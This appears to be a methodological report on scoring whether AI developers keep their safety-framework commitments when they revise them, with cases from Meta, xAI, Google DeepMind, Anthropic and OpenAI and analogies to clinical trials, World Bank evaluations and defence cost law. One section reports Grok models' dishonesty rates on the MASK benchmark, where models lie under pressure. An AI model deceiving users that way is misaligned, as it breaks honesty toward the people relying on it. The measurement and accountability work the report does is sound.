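Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" at most a day before it launched a new model. xAI dropped its limit on how often a model may lie just over a week before it launched one. Such timing suggests that a company loosened a rule because it was about to break it, but companies revise frameworks and release models so often that the two can happen close together by coincidence. A scorer therefore needs a test that doesn't rely mainly on timing.

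### Five questions, in order

1. Would the later action have breached the old wording?
2. Before the revision, was the old condition met or close to being met, and did the developer know?
3. How many days separate the revision from the action?
4. What reason did the developer give, and does it fit the change?
5. Did the developer put anything of equal force in place of the old wording?

The scorer should first check whether the old wording allowed the action. If it did, the test ends because the revision didn't pre-empt a breach, however suspicious the timing looks. The scorer should read the old wording as a reasonable reader would have on the day before the revision, and record if there are two fair readings.

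Evidence of what the developer knew can come from dated test results, a model's safety report, or staff who say when testing finished. The absence of a formal finding is weak evidence that the developer didn't know. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky saying that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". (He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result.)

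The count of days between the weakening and the breach should start when outsiders could first read the new text. A short gap makes it more likely that the developer knew a breach was coming, since a company has usually finished most of its testing a week before it launches a model. A long gap doesn't rule this out, because companies plan releases months ahead.

A developer's reason for weakening a commitment fits if it explains that particular change. "We have learned a lot since the last version" could accompany any revision. It also helps to ask whether the developer could have given the same reason a year earlier and, if so, why it didn't.

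A replacement has equal force only if the developer could fail it. An outsider should be able to describe a test result that would stop the developer from going ahead.

| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Established | The action clearly breached the old wording, and the developer knew before the revision that the condition was met or close |
| Possible | The action breached the old wording on one fair reading but not another, or a missing fact leaves the breach or the developer's knowledge in doubt |
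| Not shown | The old wording allowed the action, its condition wasn't met, or the developer hasn't yet done anything that the old wording forbade |

The number of days, the reason and the replacement belong in a note beside the grade. They can make a "possible" case look stronger or weaker, but they can't turn it into an established one.

A weakening can be pre-emptive whatever the developer knew, but "established" also requires knowledge, because a developer might loosen a rule in good faith and, two years later, release a model that nobody foresaw under the looser rule. That release would still breach the original text, but it would have little to do with the revision.

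The invented developer rated a model High on 3 June, softened its ban on 10 June and released the model on 17 June. The grade is "established" because the March wording prohibited the release outright and the testers had their result a week before the edit. If they had rated the model on 12 June instead, the grade would be "possible", unless earlier tests had already pointed towards High.

"Established" is not a finding of misconduct. A developer that changes a rule openly gives people a chance to object, unlike one that keeps the rule and ignores it. Scoring the open change as worse would reward developers for ignoring their rules.

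### How often the dates match by chance

Suppose a developer releases a model every 42 days and revises its framework on dates unrelated to its releases. A revision then has a one in six chance (7/42) of falling in the seven days before a release.

One match is therefore weak evidence, and it gets weaker as the scorer checks more revisions. The chance that at least one of *n* unrelated revisions falls in the week before a release is 1 − (5/6)^*n*.

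| Revisions checked | Matches expected by chance | Chance of at least one match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 52% |
| 8 | 1.3 | 77% |
| 19 | 3.2 | 97% |

Zhu's corpus contains nineteen revisions between labelled versions. If all the developers released models at this pace, we would expect about three matches among the nineteen even if no company had ever timed a revision. For a developer with eight revisions, such as Anthropic, it would take four matches to make chance an unlikely explanation (about 3%).

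The chance of a match depends on how far apart releases are and how long the window is. xAI, which now trades as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.6 about five weeks after Grok 4.5. At that pace, the chance of a match within seven days rises to 20%. With releases still 42 days apart but a 30-day window, it rises to 71%. Scorers should therefore fix the window, and decide which releases count, before they look at any dates.

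More matches than chance predicts would still not prove pre-emption. Companies have an innocent reason to publish a framework and a model together, since the model's safety report usually refers to the framework and the same people often work on both. The one-in-six chance rate assumes that the two dates are unrelated, so innocent matches will be more common than that when a company publishes both together.

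### The clinical-trial standard

Medical researchers worked on a similar problem long before AI companies had frameworks. Before a trial begins, researchers register the outcome they will measure, such as deaths within a year. If they could switch to whichever outcome had improved after seeing the results, a useless drug could look effective, because some outcome usually improves by luck. So reviewers judge a changed outcome mainly by whether the researchers declared the change and made it before they saw the data. Under CONSORT, the reporting guideline that leading journals endorse, authors should report and explain any change to the outcomes after a trial began.

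The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at Oxford, checked whether authors and journals followed this rule. For six weeks from October 2015, the team took every trial published in five leading medical journals and compared the outcomes in the paper with those in the trial's earlier protocol or registry entry. It accepted a changed outcome if the authors declared it. Nine of the 67 trials had no problems. Across all 67, authors left out 354 outcomes they had promised to report and added 357 new ones without declaring them. The team wrote to the journals about the other 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

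For a safety framework, the old wording is like a study's registered outcome, and the next model's test results are like the study's data.

| | Revised before results for the next model | Revised after results |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | An ordinary revision | The developer should show that its reason doesn't depend on the results |
| Not declared | Poor disclosure, but little sign of pre-emption | The strongest ground for suspicion |

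The comparison with clinical trials has limits, because developers test models throughout training and rarely have a clear point at which to set rules before seeing any results. They also sometimes learn from the results that a test measures the wrong thing, and then it makes sense to replace it. A developer could do so without inviting suspicion by applying the new rule from the next model onwards and keeping the old rule for the model it has already tested. It could also state in each changelog which models it was testing at the time and whether any was close to a threshold. The developer would have to provide this record itself, because no outside registry keeps dated copies of frameworks as trial registries do for trials.

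### Meta and the launch of Muse Spark

Zhu's corpus dates version 2 of Meta's framework to 7 April 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), dated 8 April, announces the new framework as published "today". Fortune (2026) reported the launch of the model, Muse Spark, on 8 April as well, so the framework was published at most one day before the launch.

Meta almost certainly had its test results by the time it published the updated framework. It says it tested Muse Spark both before and after adding safeguards, under a process that followed that framework. In clinical trial terms, Meta declared the change but published it after seeing the data. It may have drafted the wording much earlier, since the tests already followed the new process.

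It is much less clear whether the release would have breached the old wording, because "Do not release" was conditional. Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* explained the old rule as a ban on release until Meta had put mitigations in place to "reduce risk to moderate levels". *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a reader's forum post reviewing the first framework, similarly summarised the duty as "mitigate that for external release". These readings matter because people made them when the old text was current, before anyone had a reason to defend or attack the 2026 edit.

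The result depends on how Meta rated Muse Spark before mitigation and on how strictly the scorer reads the old rule:

| Muse Spark before and after mitigation | Old rule as a flat ban | Old rule as "mitigate, then release" | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower from the start | Not triggered | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| High, then reduced to moderate | Breach | Kept | Kept |
| High, and not reduced to moderate | Breach | Breach | Breach |

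The edit changes the score only in the middle row, and only for someone who reads the old rule as a flat ban. Meta concluded in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) that its safeguards "reduce catastrophic risks to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI". That describes the model after mitigation, so it doesn't settle which row applies. Meta's new framework requires these reports to include the rating and its justification, so scorers can check them there. The case scores "possible" if the rating before mitigation was High and "not shown" if it was moderate or lower.

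Meta explained the change by calling the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous", which is partly right. Meta added loss of control to its list of risks and promised a preparedness report for each frontier release. It also widened the High threshold, which now covers any model that could "substantially contribute" to one of its threat scenarios. Over the same period, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), although the index covers a company's safety practices as a whole and not this clause. None of this explains why Meta needed to remove "Do not release". If Meta only wanted to make the old exception clearer, it could have said so.

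Another edit in the same revision may matter more later. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* said of a model that reaches the critical threshold and can't be mitigated, "we will stop development". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* drops those words from the same sentence and gives the measure for a critical model as "Develop with Mitigations". Meta still allows development to continue only if it can bring the risk down, but it describes the required level as "acceptable" in one place and "moderate or lower" in another. If Meta ever continues to develop a critical model, it could claim compliance under the looser phrase. No such case is known, so this change is "not shown" for now.

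### xAI and the MASK limit

MASK is a benchmark that compares what a model says when pressured to lie with what it says when asked neutrally. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, xAI promised to deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK. The limit was generous, since xAI's flagship at the time, Grok 4, scored 43%. xAI repeated the limit in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, alongside a limit of fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous biology and chemistry questions answered. Neither number appears in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June.

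| Model | Release or report | Dishonesty rate | Test | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK | 50% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | MASK | 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified | None |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified | None |

The first two rates come from Gallagher. Gallagher calls the 49% an honesty rate, but the remark that it was just below the limit fits only a dishonesty rate. The other rates come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

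The next model after the revision was Grok 4.5. *Model Drop* (2026) gives its release date as 8 July. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, gives 9 July and notes that it came without a model card, which the company published on 14 July. If xAI released a model every five weeks, a release would fall within nine days after the revision by chance about one time in four.

The published numbers suggest that Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 would both have passed the old limit easily. But xAI changed the test as well as the rule. Under MASK-Rectified, it no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. So the 0.67% score isn't comparable with the old 50% limit, and part of the fall from the predecessor's 27% may come from the new grading. For Grok 4.5 to have failed the old test, though, about 49 of every 100 answers would have to be role-play that the new grading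 excuses. That's hard to believe when its predecessor was dishonest only 27% of the time under the earlier grading, but a scorer with access to the answers could rule out the possibility.

The result is similar for the limit on dangerous questions. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5, with all its safeguards on, refused 97.9% of dangerous biology questions and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry questions. It therefore failed on about 2% and 3%, below the old limit of 5%, although that limit may have applied to a different set of questions.

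The grade for both limits is "not shown". The last score published before the revision was far below the MASK limit, so xAI had no obvious need to remove the limit. xAI published no reason for removing it, which might be a separate problem under California's law.

There is a decent case for dropping the MASK limit. The critical review *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued in 2025 that the benchmark has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". But instead of adopting a better number, xAI now says it will proceed only if it determines that a model's risks are acceptable. This condition is broader than the old limits because it covers development and use as well as release, but an outsider can't name a score that would fail it. In the card for Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI calls the MASK result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

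### Loosening a rule after the disputed action

The clearest conflict between xAI's conduct and its MASK limit came ten months before the company dropped the limit. About a week after setting it, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored almost 22 points above the limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the company's explanation that the model was meant for coding and wouldn't be widely used as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". The limit contained no exception for coding models, so the release breached the text in force, and removing the rule in 2026 doesn't change that.

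Google DeepMind's framework provides a less clear example. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that, by Gallagher's account, scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The framework then in force required a new risk assessment after a material increase in performance. Google first told Gallagher's organisation that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations. Sixty-four days after the release, it published version 3.1 of the framework, which narrowed the duty to reassess upgraded models.

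The change came after the February release, so a scorer should judge that release under version 3.0, which Google's further evaluations may have satisfied. The next upgrade of this kind would fall under the looser wording. The scorer should then ask the five questions again and treat the February dispute as evidence that Google knew which releases the old rule would cover.

### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

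On 14 May 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2 of its policy, which changed a footnote on the security that ASL-3 models need. On 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, pointed out this sequence the next day. On his reading, the standard no longer required Anthropic to protect the model from theft by "sophisticated insiders", Anthropic's term for employees who already had access to systems that process the model's weights.

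The release satisfied the new wording, but it breached the old wording unless Anthropic's security could already stop such employees. Outsiders can't tell whether it could, because a company has good reason not to publish how an employee might steal its models.

The rest of the evidence suggests a connection. The change came eight days before the release, when Anthropic must have known that it might need ASL-3 protections. Anthropic did not replace the requirement it dropped. It did declare the change and provide a redline, but this was like declaring a change to a trial after most of the data were in.

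As Greenblatt summarised it, Anthropic's reason was that theft of the model adds little to the main danger that triggered ASL-3, amateurs using the model to help make weapons. This reason fits the change reasonably well, because amateurs would probably misuse the public product rather than steal the weights. But the same was true on 31 March, when Anthropic published version 2.1 with the stricter footnote. Greenblatt also doubted that the change was as small as Anthropic claimed. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees had the relevant access, and criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account.

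The grade is "possible". It could rise or fall if Anthropic let an independent reviewer say, without giving details, whether its security on 22 May met the version 2.1 standard.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Unlike the other changes, the clause that OpenAI added in April 2025 leaves the safeguards for High and Critical models in place but allows OpenAI to adjust them if another developer releases a comparably risky system without similar protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the overall risk whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less.

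OpenAI's conditions require it to confirm that the rival's release has changed the risk, judge that its adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The scorer should count days from the first use of the clause, not from its publication. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, the day after it published the new framework, but it concluded that neither model reached High, so there were no High safeguards to adjust.

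The clause is fairly easy to track because OpenAI must acknowledge any adjustment it makes. Using the clause quietly would breach the new text as well as the old. OpenAI didn't rely on it in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. No use of the clause is known, so the grade is "not shown".

The reason fits a narrow case, in which a rival has already made a dangerous capability freely available and OpenAI's safeguards no longer keep it from anyone. It fits less well when the rival's system is expensive, restricted or less capable, because OpenAI's safeguards would still keep the capability from some people. A scorer judging a future use of this reason should start with how many people could get the same help from the rival's model.

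In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. Zhu's corpus, with a codebook frozen on 3 September, contains no OpenAI version later than April 2025, so it has no new wording to compare. The announcement alone can't establish whether the rewrite will strengthen or weaken the rules. The same revision could add safeguards for models that OpenAI uses internally and raise the threshold at which those safeguards apply.

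The dispute over whether a model that OpenAI used internally in July had reached Critical has to be decided under the April 2025 definition, whatever the new rules contain. If the rewrite narrows that definition, the scorer should test the next release that benefits from the change, and OpenAI could hardly say it hadn't foreseen the question.

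## Calculating adherence under each choice of text

Once a scorer has coded the revisions and checked what the developer did, the arithmetic is short, but deciding which commitments to count in each total is harder.

### Two rates and a gap

An adherence rate is the number of commitments the developer kept divided by the number of triggered commitments. A two-text score needs this rate for each text and the difference between the two rates.

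- **Text in force:** *F* = commitments kept as worded on the date of the action / triggered commitments in that wording
- **Original text:** *O* = commitments kept as first worded / triggered commitments in the first wording
- **Gap:** *G* = *F* − *O*, in percentage points

The original total covers the commitments that existed when the scoring period began. A commitment the developer adds during the period counts towards *F* immediately and towards *O* from the next period.

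The scorer has to count triggered commitments separately for each text, because a revision can change the condition as well as the duty. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research used to cover models that could speed up progress enough, and now covers only models that someone has used to do so. If nobody has used a capable model that way, a duty attached to the threshold counts in the denominator of *O* but not of *F*, so the developer can ignore the duty without lowering its score against the text in force.

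The gap is usually positive because most revisions loosen commitments more than they tighten them. It is negative when a developer tightens its commitments and then fails to meet the stricter wording.

### A worked case with twenty commitments

Suppose a developer starts the year with 20 commitments and revises its framework once. It leaves 12 unchanged, weakens five, removes three and adds four. All its conduct relevant to the changed commitments comes after the revision.

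The company keeps 10 of the 12 unchanged commitments and breaks two. It meets the new wording of all five weakened commitments but fails the old wording of three. It does what two of the three deleted sentences prohibited, and the third applies only under a condition that never arises. It keeps all four new commitments.

| Group | Commitments | Kept against the text in force | Kept against the original text |
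|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Weakened | 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Removed | 3 | – | 0 of 2 |
| Added | 4 | 4 of 4 | – |
| Total | 24 | 19 of 21 (90%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |

The gap is 27 points. A scorer who uses the original text but drops the removed commitments gets 12 of 17, or 71%. That is too high here because the developer acted against both of the removed commitments that came due.

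Of the 27 points, rewording accounts for about 18, removal for seven and additions for two. Dropping the removed commitments raises the score from 63% to 71%, scoring the weakened commitments against their new wording raises it to 88% (15 of 17), and including the added ones raises it to 90%. These shares depend somewhat on the order of the steps. If the scorer switches the wording before dropping the removed commitments, rewording accounts for 16 points and removal for nine.

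The percentages are less informative than the four counts behind them:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Kept as written | 12 |
| Kept only as amended | 3 |
| Removed before a breach | 2 |
| Broken | 2 |

These add up to the 19 original commitments that came due. The scorer should also note that the developer removed one commitment before anything triggered it, and added and kept four. Readers can recalculate every percentage above from these six numbers. For example, under the text in force, the developer kept 19 commitments (12 as written, three only as amended and four additions) and broke two, for a total of 21.

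"Kept only as amended" describes the result, not the motive. Whether any of the three weakenings was pre-emptive in the stronger, "established" sense depends on what the developer knew at the time. Two less common results may also need their own lines: a removed commitment that the developer still honoured, and a tightened commitment that it kept as first written but broke as amended.

Real cases have more gaps in the evidence. If outsiders couldn't see whether the developer did what the two deleted sentences had forbidden, the original score would lie between 12 of 19 (63%) and 14 of 19 (74%), and the scorer should report that range. Disputed commitments also produce a range. If critics and the developer disagree about whether the developer kept one of the 10 unchanged commitments that the table counts as kept, the score against the text in force runs from 86% to 90%.

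### The World Bank's split rating

The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Guidance Manual for Independent Evaluation Group Validators* (2024) gives a method for rating projects whose objectives change midway. Bank staff evaluate each project when it closes, and the group checks their work. If a revision makes a project less ambitious, evaluators normally rate its outcome on a six-point scale, once against the original objectives and once against the revised ones. They then average the two ratings, weighting them by the shares of the money the Bank paid out before and after it approved the revision.

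The method is meant to hold projects to the results they promised without penalising reasonable adaptation. It also discourages late "lowering of the bar", which means cutting a target to match poor results when circumstances haven't changed.

The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Reference Annex Illustrative Examples for Independent Evaluation Group Validators* (2024) includes a worked example that shows how the choice of text affects the score. The example is a project in Nairobi whose targets the Bank revised in 2017 and again in 2019.

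| People who would gain | Original target | Target from 2017 | Target from 2019 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved sanitation | 100,000 | 10,000 | 14,000 | About 49,000 |
| Better access to a commuter rail station | 500,000 | 350,000 | 280,000 | About 350,000 |

The project missed both original targets and met all the revised ones. Evaluators rated it 3 ("moderately unsatisfactory") against the original targets and 5 ("satisfactory") against each revised set. About a third of the money was paid out while each set was in force, so the weighted average rating was about 4.3, which rounds to 4 ("moderately satisfactory").

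An AI safety framework doesn't have disbursements, but a scorer could use time. If the developer with 20 commitments spent 60% of the period under the old text, its split score would be:

0.6 × 63% + 0.4 × 90% = 74%

Time is a poor substitute for money as a weight. If the developer had revised its framework after 10% of the period, the same conduct would score 88%. If it had waited until 95%, the score would be 65%. This pattern suits the World Bank, which wants to reward teams that spot problems early, but in AI an early weakening can remove a safeguard just as completely as a late one. A scorer could instead use the share of model releases that happened under each text. If one of four releases came before the revision, the score would be 84%.

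The World Bank's evaluators apply revised objectives to the whole life of a project, including the years before the revision. That makes sense for targets such as the number of people with sanitation, which evaluators measure when the project ends. This part of their method doesn't carry over to safety frameworks, because it would mean judging a January release by a sentence written in June. The calculation above avoids this by using the rate against the text in force as the second score.

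The rules on when to split are more useful to a scorer than the weighted average:

- **The project became less ambitious:** evaluators generally use the split rating, even if the Bank cut the funding in proportion.
- **It became more ambitious:** they generally use the revised objectives alone.
- **Its ambition stayed the same:** they can use the revised objectives alone, but Bank staff have to show that the level of difficulty didn't change.

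The last rule's burden of proof would help with changes that a developer presents as clarifications. For example, Anthropic specified what "doubling" meant in version 3.1, and a scorer following this rule would not use the new wording alone unless Anthropic could show that the threshold was no harder to reach than before.

The worked examples also show that a deleted target can easily drop out of a score. In Nairobi, the Bank deleted a target on rubbish collection in 2017 because the project had moved from collection to disposal. The evaluators then reported that the project had met two of four original targets, leaving out the deleted one. In a Liberian health project, the Bank dropped an objective on infectious diseases, but the evaluators still rated progress on it as "negligible" when they scored the project against its original objectives. The Liberian approach is the better model for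 a tally of safety commitments, because a developer then can't improve its original score by deleting a promise.

The main problem with a split score is that 74% could describe many different records. A developer that kept 74% of its commitments under both texts would get the same figure as this one, even though its revisions had no effect on its adherence rate. A scorer who uses a split score should report it only as an extra figure after the two rates. The World Bank's tables likewise print every separate rating above the average.

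### Cost overruns and the original baseline

American law on weapons costs also uses two reference points but doesn't average them. The Nunn-McCurdy Act requires the Department of Defense to notify Congress when the cost per unit of a major weapons programme rises too far above an earlier estimate, or baseline. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* gives the limits:

| | Over the current baseline | Over the original baseline |
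|---|---|---|
| Significant breach | 15% or more | 30% or more |
| Critical breach | 25% or more | 50% or more |

The law once used only the current baseline, which the department could replace during a programme. Suppose a missile is meant to cost $100 million, its cost rises by 14% three times, and the department adopts a new baseline after each rise. The missile now costs $148 million, but Congress never receives a breach notice because no single rise reaches the 15% limit. Against the original baseline, the increase is 48%, which is well past the 30% limit and just short of a critical breach.

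Something similar happened in real US defence programmes. *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that a new baseline "resets the measurement of cost growth to zero". The Defense Department reported that the unit cost of the F/A-22 fighter had fallen by 0.33% in the four months since its latest baseline, but not that it had risen by 72% over 143 months. For the Stryker armoured vehicle, the department reported a rise of 1.34% in the two months since the last baseline, while the cost had grown by 21% in a year.

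Congress added the original baseline in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2006. According to the Congressional Research Service, this stops the department from avoiding a breach by adopting a new baseline.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that revises its framework often. Each revision might loosen only a few commitments, so a scorer who always compares the latest version with the one before would see a series of small changes, and would have to compare it with the starting text to see the total change.

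The law allows twice as much growth against the original baseline as against the current one, which leaves room for plans to change. GAO also accepted that a new baseline is a useful management tool when a programme can no longer meet its old goals. A breach of the original baseline doesn't prove mismanagement, but it obliges the department to explain the increase to Congress. A critical breach ends the programme unless the Secretary of Defense certifies that it should continue.

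The department can revise an original baseline only after a critical breach, when the overrun is already on record. A scorer could similarly treat a developer's amended wording as the new "original" text only after recording the result under the old wording. Without resets, the original text would eventually be too old to be a useful comparison. But resets can also hide the problem that the original baseline was meant to expose. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that 36 programmes had exceeded their original estimates, including the F-22A, which was more than 50% over. The F-22A didn't count as a breach because the rule change had also let the department replace its original estimate with the current one.

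### How many commitments could a revision affect?

Before checking any conduct, a scorer can work out how many commitments a change of text could flatter. A commitment can go from "broken" against the original text to "kept" or absent against the text in force only if the developer weakened, removed or relocated it. Zhu counted these for twelve revisions, so dividing by the number of commitments in the old text gives each revision's exposure:

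| Revision | Commitments in the old text | Weakened, removed or relocated | Exposure | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 81% | 26 |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 41 | 30 | 73% | 10 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 17 | 11 | 65% | 9 |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 64% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 52% | 8 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 50% | 10 |
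| xAI, February to August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 40% | 7 |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 40 | 9 | 23% | 8 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 | 22% | 57 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 15% | 11 |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | 42 | 1 | 2% | 0 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 2% | 5 |

Exposure is an upper limit on how many results the choice of text can change. Anthropic's exposure of 56 doesn't mean that the company broke any promises. Many of the 56 may never come due, the company may keep doing what the old wording required, or a relocated promise may be just as binding in its new document. In the invented case, the developer weakened or removed eight of its 20 commitments, an exposure of 40%, but the choice of text changed the result for only five.

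The table is most useful for deciding which commitments to check. Comparing Meta's conduct with both texts means checking 11 old commitments, while doing the same for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy means checking 56. The table also shows how much the two scores could differ. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's counts kept every commitment in its new text but used all the freedom it had gained, and every commitment came due. It would score 100% against the text in force and 19% (13 of 69) against the previous version.

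Loosening also accumulates from one revision to the next. Only 13 of the 69 commitments in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy reached version 3.0 without any loosening. Version 1.0 had 73 commitments. If each corresponds to at most one commitment in a later version, no more than 13 of the 73 (18%) can have reached version 3.0 without any loosening along the way. The true number may be lower, because Anthropic also loosened 47 of the 73 in its first revision.

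A small revision may weaken very few commitments. When Zhu separately traced Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, only four of 60 existing commitments (7%) got weaker, so the choice between those two texts will rarely matter.

Exposure limits how many commitments can change their result, but not how many percentage points can separate the two scores. Suppose a developer has 10 commitments. It keeps four and breaks five, all unchanged, and weakens the tenth so that its conduct meets only the new wording. It then adds 40 easy commitments and keeps them all. Its exposure is 10%, but it scores 40% against the original text (4 of 10) and 90% against the text in force (45 of 50).

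### Added commitments

In the case with 20 commitments, the four additions raised the score against the text in force by only two points. Additions could matter much more in a revision like Meta's, which added more commitments than the old text contained. A developer that kept 35 of 49 commitments would score 71%. If it added 57 more and kept them all, its score would rise to 92 of 106, or 87%, although it would still have broken 14 commitments.

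Scorers should still report additions, but on a separate line, such as "4 added, 4 kept". A new duty to publish a safety report for every model is a real gain, and ignoring it would give developers less reason to promise more.

The original rate could also defensibly include commitments added during the period, scored against their first wording. The developer in the worked case would then score 16 of 23, or 70%, and the gap would shrink from 27 points to 21. But a developer could then dilute an old breach with new promises it knows it will keep. Fixing the list at the start of the period prevents this, and the new commitments still count from the next period.

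The opposite distortion happens when a developer deletes promises it was keeping. A developer that breaks two of its 20 commitments scores 90%. If it then deletes 10 of the 18 it was keeping, its score against the text in force drops to 80%, although its conduct hasn't changed. Weapons programmes have a similar problem with unit costs. The Department of Defense once cut an order for small bombs from 24,000 to 12,600. The price of buying each bomb fell, but the programme's fixed costs were spread over fewer bombs, so the official unit cost rose by 17% and caused a significant cost breach. Congress later softened the consequences for programmes whose unit costs rise mainly because the department changes the quantity. A scorer can deal with the problem in adherence scores by always printing the counts, such as 18 of 20 or 8 of 10, beside the percentage.

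### Weighting by importance

Counting every commitment equally gives a promise to hold back a dangerous model the same weight as a promise to discuss the framework once a year. It also gives the most weight to the subjects the developer writes about at greatest length. Across the twelve revisions, Zhu found 86 material changes to governance commitments and 60 to commitments about what a test result leads to.

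A scorer can address this by giving important commitments more weight, but the choice of weights can change the score as much as the choice of text. Suppose four of the 19 original commitments that came due concern what the developer must do after a dangerous test result, and the scorer gives each of those four triple weight.

| Where the four important commitments fall | Original text | Text in force | Gap |
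|---|---|---|---|
| No extra weight | 63% | 90% | 27 points |
| All four kept as written | 74% | 93% | 19 points |
| One kept as written, one kept only as amended, two removed before a breach | 52% | 92% | 40 points |

In the last row, the developer loosened or deleted most of its important promises and then acted against them. Its score against the text in force still rises slightly because the two deleted promises have no weight in that text. Weighting therefore helps most with the original text, where the deleted promises still count toward the total.

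A scorer who knows the results can choose weights that produce almost any conclusion. So scorers need to publish the weights before they start scoring, and they should report the unweighted score beside the weighted one.

The World Bank avoids some of this by using limits instead of weights for parts of its rating. A project can't earn "moderately satisfactory" or better unless its rating for achieving its objectives is at least "substantial", however well it did on relevance and efficiency. A scorer could likewise name a few essential commitments in advance and report any breach of them at the top, whatever the overall percentage. This works best when few commitments qualify, because a scorer who treats half the list as essential is back to counting everything equally.

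The scorer also has to decide how to count commitments that come due repeatedly. Suppose a developer promises a safety report with each release and publishes one for three releases out of four. If the scorer counts commitments, the promise is broken and contributes zero out of one. If the scorer counts occasions, it contributes three out of four, but a promise that comes due monthly then outweighs one that comes due once. Counting each commitment once, as broken if the developer ever broke it, is simpler and stricter. The scorer can note the number of occasions so that readers can distinguish one late report from a habit.

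### Splitting one promise into several

Suppose the scorer counts a promise to test for biological, chemical, cyber and loss-of-control risks as four commitments and not one. In the worked case, the effect depends on which commitment that is:

| Which commitment the scorer splits | Original text | Text in force |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 19 (63%) | 19 of 21 (90%) |
| One of the two broken ones | 12 of 22 (55%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
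| One kept as written | 15 of 22 (68%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |

The last two rows differ by 13 points on either text because of one choice about one sentence. Zhu's strict rate of silent changes is similarly sensitive. It fell from 64% to 49% with sections as the unit, but it is 58% if a section counts as silent whenever most of its changes are silent.

The scorer should therefore split the original text into commitments before looking at the developer's conduct, and then use the same units for the text in force. If a revision turns one promise into three sentences, they should still count as one commitment with three parts, because otherwise a developer could raise its score by writing more. If the parts have different results, each can count as a fraction of the commitment. A developer that tested for three of the four risks would get three-quarters of the credit for that commitment, and the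 weight of the other promises would stay the same.

Fractional scores can make a serious omission look minor. A score of three-quarters sounds respectable even if the missing test was the one that mattered. Naming the missing part beside the score largely solves this.

### Intervals for small counts

Few commitments come due in any one period, so a single breach can move the percentage a lot. An interval shows how much weight the figure can bear. Zhu uses the Wilson interval, which suits small counts. For a share *p* of *n* commitments, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

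(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), fails when the count is small and the share is close to 100%. For 19 of 21 it gives a range from 78% to 103%, but a share can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval always stays between 0% and 100%.

| Count | Share | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Text in force, 19 of 21 | 90% | 71% to 97% |
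| Original text, 12 of 19 | 63% | 41% to 81% |
| Original text without removed items, 12 of 17 | 71% | 47% to 87% |
| Another developer, 15 of 19 | 79% | 57% to 91% |
| A developer with a short record, 4 of 4 | 100% | 51% to 100% |

The intervals for the developers with 15 of 19 and 12 of 19 overlap so much that ranking them would be unwise. The perfect record in the last row is also weak evidence, because a company that has had to act on only four promises could easily keep all four even if it would break one in five over the long run.

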